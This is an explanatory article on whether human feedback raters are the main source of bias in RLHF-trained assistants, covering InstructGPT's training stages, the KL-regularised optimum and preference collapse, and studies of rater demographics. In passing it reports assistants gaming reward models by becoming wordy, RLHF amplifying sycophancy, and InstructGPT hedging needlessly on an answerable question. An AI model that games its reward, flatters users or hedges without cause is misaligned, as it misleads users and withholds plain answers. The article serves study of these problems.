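# Are human feedback raters the main source of bias in RLHF-trained assistants?

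## What is the claim about raters, and how is an assistant trained?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. This step, called pretraining, produces the base model. The developer then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. The people who make those judgements are raters (papers also call them annotators, labelers or reviewers). Training on their judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

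Trained assistants have biases, which may include leaning towards one political side or flattering the person asking. You can't tell from an assistant's answers alone which part of its training caused a bias. People often blame the raters, a view that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave some authority in March 2023.

The podcast host Lex Fridman interviewed Altman six days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman first asks whether a company's employees affect the bias of its system. "100%," Altman replies, and says OpenAI tries to stay out of the San Francisco "groupthink bubble". Fridman then asks whether anyone can separate the model's bias from the employees' bias. Altman doesn't say yes or no, but says he is "most nervous about" the bias of the human feedback raters. When Fridman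 asks how OpenAI selects them, Altman calls this "the part that we understand the least well". He says OpenAI is "great at the pre-training machinery" but is still working out how to choose raters, how to check that they form a representative sample and how to use different ones for different places.

Altman said he was nervous about rater bias, not that it was the largest bias or that it was easy to control. People get nervous about things they can't measure, and he had just been asked about a different group, the employees. If anything, he implied that rater bias was harder to control than bias from pretraining, since he thought OpenAI had mastered pretraining (though being good at building capable base models doesn't make a company good at removing the slant from web text). New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword* printed the remark without Fridman's question or Altman's line about understanding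 this part least, so its readers saw an unqualified statement about raters. A month before the interview, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) made a more modest claim. It described the demographics of raters as "an additional source of potential bias", after explaining that models also learn some of the biases in their pretraining text.

The popular claim that raters skew an assistant more than the pretrained model does, and that their skew is easier to fix, grew out of such remarks. Testing it requires separating rater bias from model bias. Rater bias is skew that would change if different people, or the same people under different instructions, judged the same answers. Model bias is skew that comes from the base model, so it would remain if the feedback stayed fixed or were perfectly balanced.

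With those terms the claim comes apart into three:

- Rater bias is larger than model bias.
- Rater bias is more controllable than model bias.
- An investigator can tell the two apart.

Any of these could be true while another is false. Rater bias could be large and hard to remove, or small and easy to remove. Comparing the sizes of the two requires telling them apart and measuring each. Control depends less on telling them apart, because a developer who keeps retraining until the assistant passes a test may correct a skew without learning where it came from.

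### One prompt through every stage

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 and announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the technical work. One of OpenAI's sample prompts was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences."

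**Pretraining.** GPT-3 had learned to continue internet text, so it continued the prompt instead of answering it. In the sample that OpenAI printed, it wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation, since a line like the prompt could well come from a list of exercises. The base model may still have the knowledge to answer, as two outputs in Lambert's *Lecture 1* show. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

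In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For the moon prompt, a contractor might write, "People flew to the moon in a big rocket. They walked around, picked up some rocks and came home." The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, a model replies to a request instead of adding more requests.

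To collect preference data, a rater next ranks several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI showed raters between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Suppose one answer to the moon prompt is the plain one about rockets and rocks, and another tells the child how American astronauts beat the Soviet Union in a race. Both are true and suit a six-year-old, but the rater still has to pick one.

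**Reward model.** Raters can't read every answer a model writes, so OpenAI trained a second model to predict their choices. OpenAI took an SFT model, removed the final layer and trained the rest to output a single score for any answer to any prompt. If the raters tended to pick the space-race version, the reward model will tend to score that version higher. It may also give higher scores to patriotic accounts of other events, on prompts that no rater saw.

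In the final stage, **preference optimization**, the SFT model generates new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO then adjusts the SFT model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a KL penalty for moving too far from where it started. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Afterward, its answer to the moon prompt began "People went to the moon". A later method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs and needs no separate reward model.

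The later stages are much smaller than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, the SFT model 4.9 and the final model 60. OpenAI put the total at under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and argued that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Even so, the labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and the size of rater bias has to be measured some other way.

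Current recipes are longer, and much of their feedback comes from other models rather than people. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2026 pipelines that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. The order of stages also varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while Apertus 1.5 does reinforcement learning before DPO. The developers of both models released a copy after each stage, so outsiders can look for the stage where a skew appears.

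### Where skew can enter

People who trace a bias to "the architecture" usually mean the whole pretrained model, including what it learned from its training text. In the technical sense, architecture is only the network's design, including how it uses earlier words, how it represents their order, and how its tokenizer splits text into pieces. GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same architecture, so it can't cause any difference between them, though it could cause a bias they share. The same is true of more recent training recipes, such as *Rufus-Air* (2026), which takes a public base model through eight further stages without changing its architecture or tokenizer.

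Architecture in the narrow sense can still play a part. Fridman told Altman about a test by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who had asked ChatGPT for positive things about Joe Biden and about Donald Trump. The text about Biden was longer, and when Peterson asked for two texts of equal length, ChatGPT failed to produce them. Altman hadn't seen the case, but said that counting words and characters is hard for these models because of how they are "architected". That could explain why ChatGPT failed to match the lengths, but not why the Biden text was longer to begin with.

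The first place to look for bias in the base model is the pretraining text. Altman said that OpenAI gathers this text from open-source databases, partnerships and the internet, and that much of the company's work goes into assembling it. Employees therefore influence the base model too, by choosing what to include and what to filter out.

Bias can also enter through demonstrations, which are complete answers that the model learns to imitate, including their writers' vocabulary and assumptions. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. Many of the prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Other models now write many of the demonstrations. The Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert describes it, uses about a million examples, mostly from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and a model trained on them can pick up whatever GPT-4o's own raters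 had rewarded.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate outputs for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To limit costs, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons, so on a question that divides people, the label could depend on which contractor received it.

Raters also work from written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of the researchers as well as the raters, since the researchers wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. In one example, InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin very likely explodes, but InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball.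 The researchers suspect that their own instructions caused this. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", so the raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score them higher. They didn't test this explanation by changing the instruction. If they are right, this is rater bias by the definition above, even though the idea came from employees. Because employees instruct the raters, Fridman's question about employees and Altman's reply about raters overlap more than they seem to.

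The optimization can also add skew. A reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters' preferences, and training the assistant hard to score well on it exaggerates the imperfections. Lambert gives the example of length: if longer answers score somewhat higher, the assistant becomes wordy, and its score can keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. Replacing the raters might not fix this, and the base model isn't necessarily the cause. Skew in the demonstrations also doesn't fit a simple choice between raters and base model, because it comes from people but not from their judgements.

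### Biased compared with what?

Bias is a systematic departure from a target, so measuring it requires a target. Suppose that nine in ten nurses in some country are women, and that a model filling in a pronoun for a nurse gives "she" a probability of 0.9. The model is unbiased if the target is accuracy about that country's workforce, but its probability is far too high if the target is equal treatment of men and women, which requires 0.5.

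Ouyang and colleagues used the second kind of target when they tested InstructGPT for social bias. They took pairs of contrasting sentences and measured, in bits of entropy, how evenly a model divided its probability between the two. An even split scores 1 bit, the maximum, and the nurse model's split of 0.9 to 0.1 would score about 0.47. By this measure InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was more biased when the prompt told it to be respectful. The researchers add that it seemed more certain of its choices in general, whether or not they were stereotypes. With a similar respectful prompt, however, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The measured effect of human feedback on this model's bias therefore depends on the target.

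Political slant has the same problem. A statistician's blog post, *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* (2023), says that OpenAI gave ChatGPT the outlook of a West Coast American liberal, which it places at the far left of mainstream American politics but on the relatively conservative side in Europe. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and a reader disputes it in the comments. Even if it is wrong, an assistant whose answers exactly matched the average European's could still be well to the left of the average American.

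The choice of target is especially hard to avoid with raters. According to *Lecture 8*, developers turn to preferences "when there is no right answer", so accuracy can't be the standard for much of what raters judge. The two accounts of the moon landing, for instance, are both true. To call the raters' choice between them biased, an investigator first has to say whose choice it should have matched, for example that of American parents, Russian parents, or everyone who uses the assistant.

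## How does a rater's choice become a model's behaviour?

In the moon landing example, let answer A be the plain account about rockets and rocks, and answer B the one about beating the Soviet Union. Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning the model gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, and that raters prefer B in 60% of comparisons. Under the standard theory of RLHF, with a common training setting, the finished assistant will give the child answer B about 95% of the time, rather than somewhere between 25% and 60%, as one might guess.

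This example uses made-up numbers in a real calculation, which needs no maths harder than a logarithm. It shows when the raters' choices will override the starting model's tendencies and when they will hardly affect them.

### From choices to scores

Raters choose between answers, but a reward model has to give each answer a score of its own. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring B to A depends only on the gap between their scores:

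P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. As B's lead grows, the chance climbs towards 100% without reaching it. Solving for the gap gives a simpler form:

r(B) − r(A) = ln [P(B preferred to A) / P(A preferred to B)]

The fraction in the brackets is the odds that B wins, so the reward gap is the logarithm of those odds, or the log-odds. In the moon example, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. An even split would give a gap of zero, and an 80% preference for B would give a gap of ln 4, about 1.39.

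Only the differences between scores affect predictions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that you can add the same number to every score without changing any prediction. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with perfect data, this recovers the true scores if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Under those conditions, the reward model represents a 60% preference as a 60% preference, so any exaggeration of that preference must arise later.

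### From scores to behaviour

Preference optimization then looks for the assistant that does best on this measure:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the assistant's answers. It is zero if the assistant behaves exactly like the starting model, and it grows as the assistant more often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting how strongly training penalises this divergence.

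The best possible assistant under this objective has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix one prompt and treat the probability of each answer as a quantity to choose, with the total fixed at 1. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so the benefit of a little more probability must be the same for every answer:

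r(y) − β × [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] = constant

Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + another constant. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the usual form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divided by the total for all answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

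Comparing two answers removes the constant. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state the result for any pair:

ln [π(B)/π(A)] = ln [π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] + (r(B) − r(A))/β

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. The assistant's final log-odds of giving the first response rather than the second are therefore the starting model's log-odds plus the raters' log-odds divided by β. Equivalently, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

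In the moon example, the starting odds of B are 25 to 75, or one third, and the raters' odds are 1.5. With β = 1, the final odds are 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5, so B rises from 25% to 33%. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, giving about 57.7. The final odds are about 19 to 1, so B rises to 95%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Starting share of B | Comparisons that B wins | Final share, β = 1 | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.01 |
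|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 33% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One in a million | 60% | 0.00015% | 0.006% | over 99.99% |

The right-hand columns are the realistic ones for chat assistants. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, raters prefer one of two answers 80% of the time, and the starting model gives each answer equally often. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

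### What decides whether raters or the starting model wins?

A slight lean among raters can therefore become a near-uniform habit in the assistant, even if no rater has an extreme preference and the raters as a group don't want that result. In the moon example, raters preferred the plain account in 40% of comparisons, yet the assistant almost never gives it. This still meets the definition of rater bias, because an evenly split panel would have prevented it. But the size of the effect comes mostly from β, which the developer chose.

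You can see how much β matters by changing one source of bias at a time. At β = 0.1, replacing the raters with a panel that prefers B in only 40% of comparisons cuts B's final share from 95% to 0.6%. Keeping the original raters but reversing the starting model, so that it gives B 75% of the time, only raises the share from 95% to 99.4%, so the raters matter far more. At β = 1 the starting model matters more, because reversing it raises B's share from 33% to 82%, while reversing the raters' preference lowers it to 18%. The raters, their opinions and the pretraining text are the same at both values of β, so whether rater bias is larger than model bias on this question depends on β, which is a property of neither the raters nor the starting model.

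According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers end up equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap between their starting log-probabilities. In the moon example, that value is 0.41/1.10, or about 0.37. If β is lower, the trained model is more likely to give the answer raters preferred. If β is higher, it is more likely to give the answer that had the higher probability in the starting model.

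If raters split evenly between two answers, the reward gap is zero, and dividing it by any β still gives zero, so the finished assistant keeps the starting model's 75/25 skew. The same thing happens when raters judge answers on something else, such as clear writing, and both answers are equally clear. A developer who recruits a perfectly representative panel that is evenly divided on a political question will therefore get back whatever slant the model already had, which may come from the demonstrations as well as from pretraining.

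Raters also can't pick an answer they are never shown. If the starting model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, multiplying by any reward leaves it at zero. Very rare answers tend to stay rare at moderate settings. When the starting model gives B once in a million answers, raters who prefer it 60% of the time leave it below 0.01% at β = 0.1. They would have to prefer it in about 80% of comparisons to bring it to even odds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds a similar limit for flattery, which optimization barely changes where the base model is already certain of its answer.

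The one strange entry in the table is at the bottom right, where a one-in-a-million answer becomes almost certain. The formula does give this result, but it's a poor prediction. Raters who compare a handful of sampled answers per prompt would almost never see such an answer, and the model would almost never generate one for PPO to reward. The reward model could still score the answer highly by generalising from similar answers, but the score would have no effect until the model generated it.

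A small set of preferences can therefore outweigh a vast corpus. The formula has no term for the amount of data behind each source, so a bigger corpus may give the model better-informed starting probabilities, but it doesn't give those probabilities extra weight. Raters also don't need many comparisons to establish a lean. A thousand independent comparisons of A and B would be enough to estimate a 60% preference to within about three percentage points. Once the reward model has learned the lean, β multiplies it.

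The effect of a rater majority depends on how strongly the model already favours one answer after training on the corpus. On many questions of opinion or style, people write both kinds of answer, and the model's starting odds may be three to one or ten to one. At β = 0.1, a rater majority of 53% for the less likely answer is enough to cancel odds of three to one, and 56% cancels odds of ten to one. On other questions the model may almost never produce the alternative, and then the same majority has no visible effect. Raters could therefore be the main source of bias in an assistant's tone but not in its underlying assumptions.

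### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues appear to have been the first to describe this as a bias of the algorithm that distorts raters' preferences. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already made a more general criticism, that the reinforcement learning objective without a penalty makes a model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. Xiao and colleagues then showed that the trained model generally doesn't reproduce the proportions in which people disagree, even when the reward model represents those people perfectly. Earlier explanations had attributed the distortion to the reward model, either because it reduced many people's preferences to one score or because it fitted too little data too closely.

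They call the extreme case, in which the assistant virtually ignores minority preferences, preference collapse. It can happen when the starting model already favours one answer 99% to 1%, because that skew can override a much more even split among raters. It can also happen when β is small, which amplifies the majority preference. With a neutral starting model and β = 0.1, any answer that people prefer more than 70% of the time ends up with a probability above 99%. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance from the starting model doesn't remove the problem.

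To check whether starting models really are that lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two random answers to each prompt with each of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's relative preference between the two answers was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that answer length explains much of this pattern. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each word or piece of a word, so a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one, regardless of content. The test therefore doesn't establish that the models were lopsided between two opinions.

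Their remedy, preference matching, removes the starting model from the objective by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many answers, with a fixed weight of 1. The optimum is then π(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x,y)), so the assistant gives the space-race answer 60% of the time regardless of the starting model.

In practice this version wrote badly. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, on average per token, and more natural text generally scores lower. For OPT-1.3B, it rose from about 7 with ordinary RLHF to over 2,300 with preference matching. One printed sample from Llama-2-7B just repeats the word "thank". Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the starting model's probabilities had kept them out of the output. The starting model's slant and its command of English are in the same term of the formula, π_ref, so you can't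 simply delete the slant and keep the English.

Xiao and colleagues therefore switched to a compromise that applies preference matching only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. They measured how far each trained model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's, with 0 as a perfect match. The compromise cut the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of 29% and 41%, but both models were still far from a match. In the Llama comparison, answers also more than doubled in average length, and their measured diversity fell. The method was also aimed at matching the reward model's preferences, which may differ from the raters'.

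Later researchers mostly accept the arithmetic but disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because a single setting controls both how close the assistant stays to the starting model and how varied its answers are. They split the penalty in two, with a weight α for variety and β for closeness. In the moon example, setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 would produce the space-race answer about 57% of the time, close to the raters' 60%.

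They tested the idea on a version of Mistral-7B, using a public set of human comparisons. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the model trained with ordinary DPO kept giving the doctor the same name. Their method produced more variety with less damage to the text than the usual approach of making each word choice more random. They say that Xiao and colleagues did no experiments "in a generative setting". This is a little unfair, because Xiao and colleagues did train two models to write answers, though they reported little about the content of those answers.

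*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the other half of the objective. On this account, maximizing average reward drives a model towards a single answer, and the KL penalty only counteracts this. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a small KL penalty preserves more variety than no penalty but is much too weak to reproduce the raters' proportions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer available to the starting model keeps some probability. The minority answer in Slocum and colleagues' 80/20 example meets this standard with a probability of about one in a million.

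Another proposal, Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the reward model with a game in which the assistant learns to give answers that win comparisons against an opponent's answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) presents this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because the assistant will mix its answers when no single answer beats all the others. With only two answers, though, one normally beats the other, so an assistant trained with the basic form of Nash learning, without a KL penalty, would tell every child about the space race. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later proved that no smooth, learnable choice of payoffs for such a game can guarantee that the assistant matches the proportions of people's preferences in general.

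Some of the collapse may also be worth keeping. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum and 40% make a mistake, the assistant shouldn't get the sum wrong 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset, and that much of this may be random error. Exaggerating the majority then works like a vote, which may be why quality fell when they set their own method to give fully proportional answers. Xiao and colleagues likewise want models to match the split among raters only on prompts without a single correct answer, but the training objective is the same for sums and political questions.

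### How real training departs from the formula

The worked example assumes that there are only two answers, that training reaches the optimum, and that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, none of which is quite true.

Real assistants can word the space-race answer in many ways, and some wordings will score higher than others. The probability of giving the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, each with its own exponential factor. When β is small, a few very high-scoring wordings can contribute more to that sum than all the others combined. The assistant could therefore end up giving the space-race answer because one stirring version scored extremely well, even though raters might prefer the plain account on average.

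Training also stops before the optimum, because PPO only approximates it and developers often stop early on purpose. Stopping early limits the drift, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the assistant is still moving towards the same skewed target. For a simple choice between two common answers, stopping early should make the real shift smaller than the formula predicts, but in other cases the result may be worse than predicted. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, on tasks a checker marks right or wrong, a small β pushes a model towards a few safe answers when it can't represent the ideal mix.

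The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β appears in the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so two developers who both report β = 0.1 may be optimizing with very different strength if their reward models use different scales. Reward models also tend to overfit their comparisons, which can make their scores overconfident. Xiao and colleagues note that β can then correct the scores as well as cause exaggeration.

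The Bradley-Terry model also can't distinguish weak preferences from disagreement between raters. If B wins 60% of comparisons, every rater could be nearly indifferent and pick B slightly more often, or 60% of raters could always pick B and the others never do. Both cases give a reward gap of 0.41. RLHF normally fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes, so the difference is lost before optimization begins.

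A single score per answer also can't represent preferences that go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the data don't fit the model, training finds the closest set of Bradley-Terry preferences, weighting each pair of answers by how often raters compared it. Whoever decides which answers raters compare therefore has some influence over the scores, even if every rater judges honestly.

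Finally, the calculation attributes the whole reward gap to the raters, but part of it may come from the language model that the developer turned into the reward model.

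## Do ratings depend on who the raters are and what they are told?

A modest change in the raters' majority can reverse an assistant's answer at the settings developers usually choose. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much real groups of raters differ and how much the developer's instructions allow them to.

### Who does the rating?

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. According to Ouyang and colleagues, candidates had to agree with the researchers roughly 75% of the time when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and had to write good replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI also asked them which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because it couldn't legally hire people by demographic group.

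Only 19 contractors answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. In a sample this small, 22% is about four people, and the contractors who didn't reply may have been different. Still, the raters don't seem demographically typical of San Francisco. However, OpenAI's researchers chose them partly because they agreed with the researchers.

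The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. If they had split in the same proportion on every comparison, 73% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16. In reality, they were probably nearly unanimous on some comparisons and close to evenly split on others.

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters without the screening test and kept their ratings out of the training data. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, so screening can't be the main reason for the first group's agreement. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left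 out, so the quirks of particular raters accounted for less than three points of accuracy. But all five groups came from one workforce, so the test couldn't detect a preference that the whole workforce shared.

Much less is publicly known about the raters the companies used in 2025 and 2026. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises press reports of outside vendors with concentrated teams and low take-home pay, and of platforms with tens of thousands of workers. The reports date from 2023 and 2024 and don't establish whether the people who label harmful content also rank assistants' answers.

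Open datasets have better records of their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Meta collected from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Anthropic's older public dataset, HH, has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 raters. HH raters averaged nearly 1,500 comparisons each, while the median in Community Alignment was 67, so one HH rater's habits could have a much larger effect on a model.

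### Do identity and beliefs change the ratings?

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questionnaires about their politics and their attitudes to race and free speech.

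Beliefs predicted the ratings well. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation between people. More conservative participants also rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44, or about a fifth of the variation, but they tended to rate the posts in African American English as more toxic. Race made little difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. A developer who balanced this panel by race alone would have missed most of the disagreement.

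A second study was closer to how developers collect labels, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but the association looked weaker, and raters' politics, gender and race were no longer significantly associated with those ratings. This may not mean that beliefs matter less in ordinary labelling, because the researchers had cut each attitude scale to a single question, and cruder measurement weakens correlations. Both studies also concern social media posts rather than an assistant's answers.

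For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. The participants held 8,011 conversations and scored the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good. In a survey beforehand, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. Alignment with values averaged only 54, and opinions varied widely. People from different backgrounds therefore largely agree that an assistant should be accurate, but not on whether it should share anyone's values.

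PRISM's participants also chose what to talk about, and some groups favoured particular topics, so a difference between two groups' scores might come from the questions they asked. A survey by Zhang and colleagues, separate from their dataset, avoids this problem. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries and showed each of them 20 of 60 prompts. Everyone who got a particular prompt saw the same four answers, two of which took opposite sides on a question of values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning. The average person in each country was near the middle, but a substantial share fell on each side. Recruiting raters from many countries therefore doesn't guarantee the right mix of opinions within any of them.

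In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also gave every group the same material, asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants on the same measure. These percentages come from a type of regression that normally measures odds, so the differences are probably smaller than they sound. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving an answer a high toxicity rating, odds 18% lower would put a man's chance at about 45%.

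People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values between 0.33 and 0.44. A rater's gender, race or politics would therefore be a poor predictor of any single rating, even where the group averages differ.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in a large set of scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Different demographic groups chose actions showing a particular trait at consistent rates. Two groups with the same overall rate could still make opposite choices in individual scenarios, but the result is a reason not to assume that a demographically narrow panel gives skewed ratings on everything.

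### Do the differences reach the model?

The most direct test is to train copies of one model on different groups' ratings. Ali and colleagues did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each comparison, they took equal numbers of ratings from two groups, such as liberals and conservatives, and trained a separate copy on each set with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the copies' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

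The copies differed by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points. The researchers also varied how they collected and combined the ratings, so the choice of raters can be compared with a developer's other decisions.

| Change in the training data | Measure | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
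| White raters instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |
| Five-point scale instead of two options | Toxicity | 4.4 points lower |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 points lower |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | 20.3 points lower |

For toxicity, who gave the ratings mattered less than how the researchers used them. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. (The last row of the table exaggerates the point because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, leaving few unanimous ones.) The raters mattered more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings raised it by only 8.3 points, and the gap between the liberals' and conservatives' models was 4.9 points, more than half that gain.

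Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings showed less emotional awareness. Perhaps conservatives also gave high ratings to less sensitive answers, which the models then learned to imitate. GPT-4o-mini also scored every model by a single standard of emotional awareness. If that standard was closer to the liberals' idea, the conservatives' models would score lower even if conservatives found them perfectly sensitive. The experiment does show that the raters' identity changed the models, but only in the quality they had rated. For example, women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

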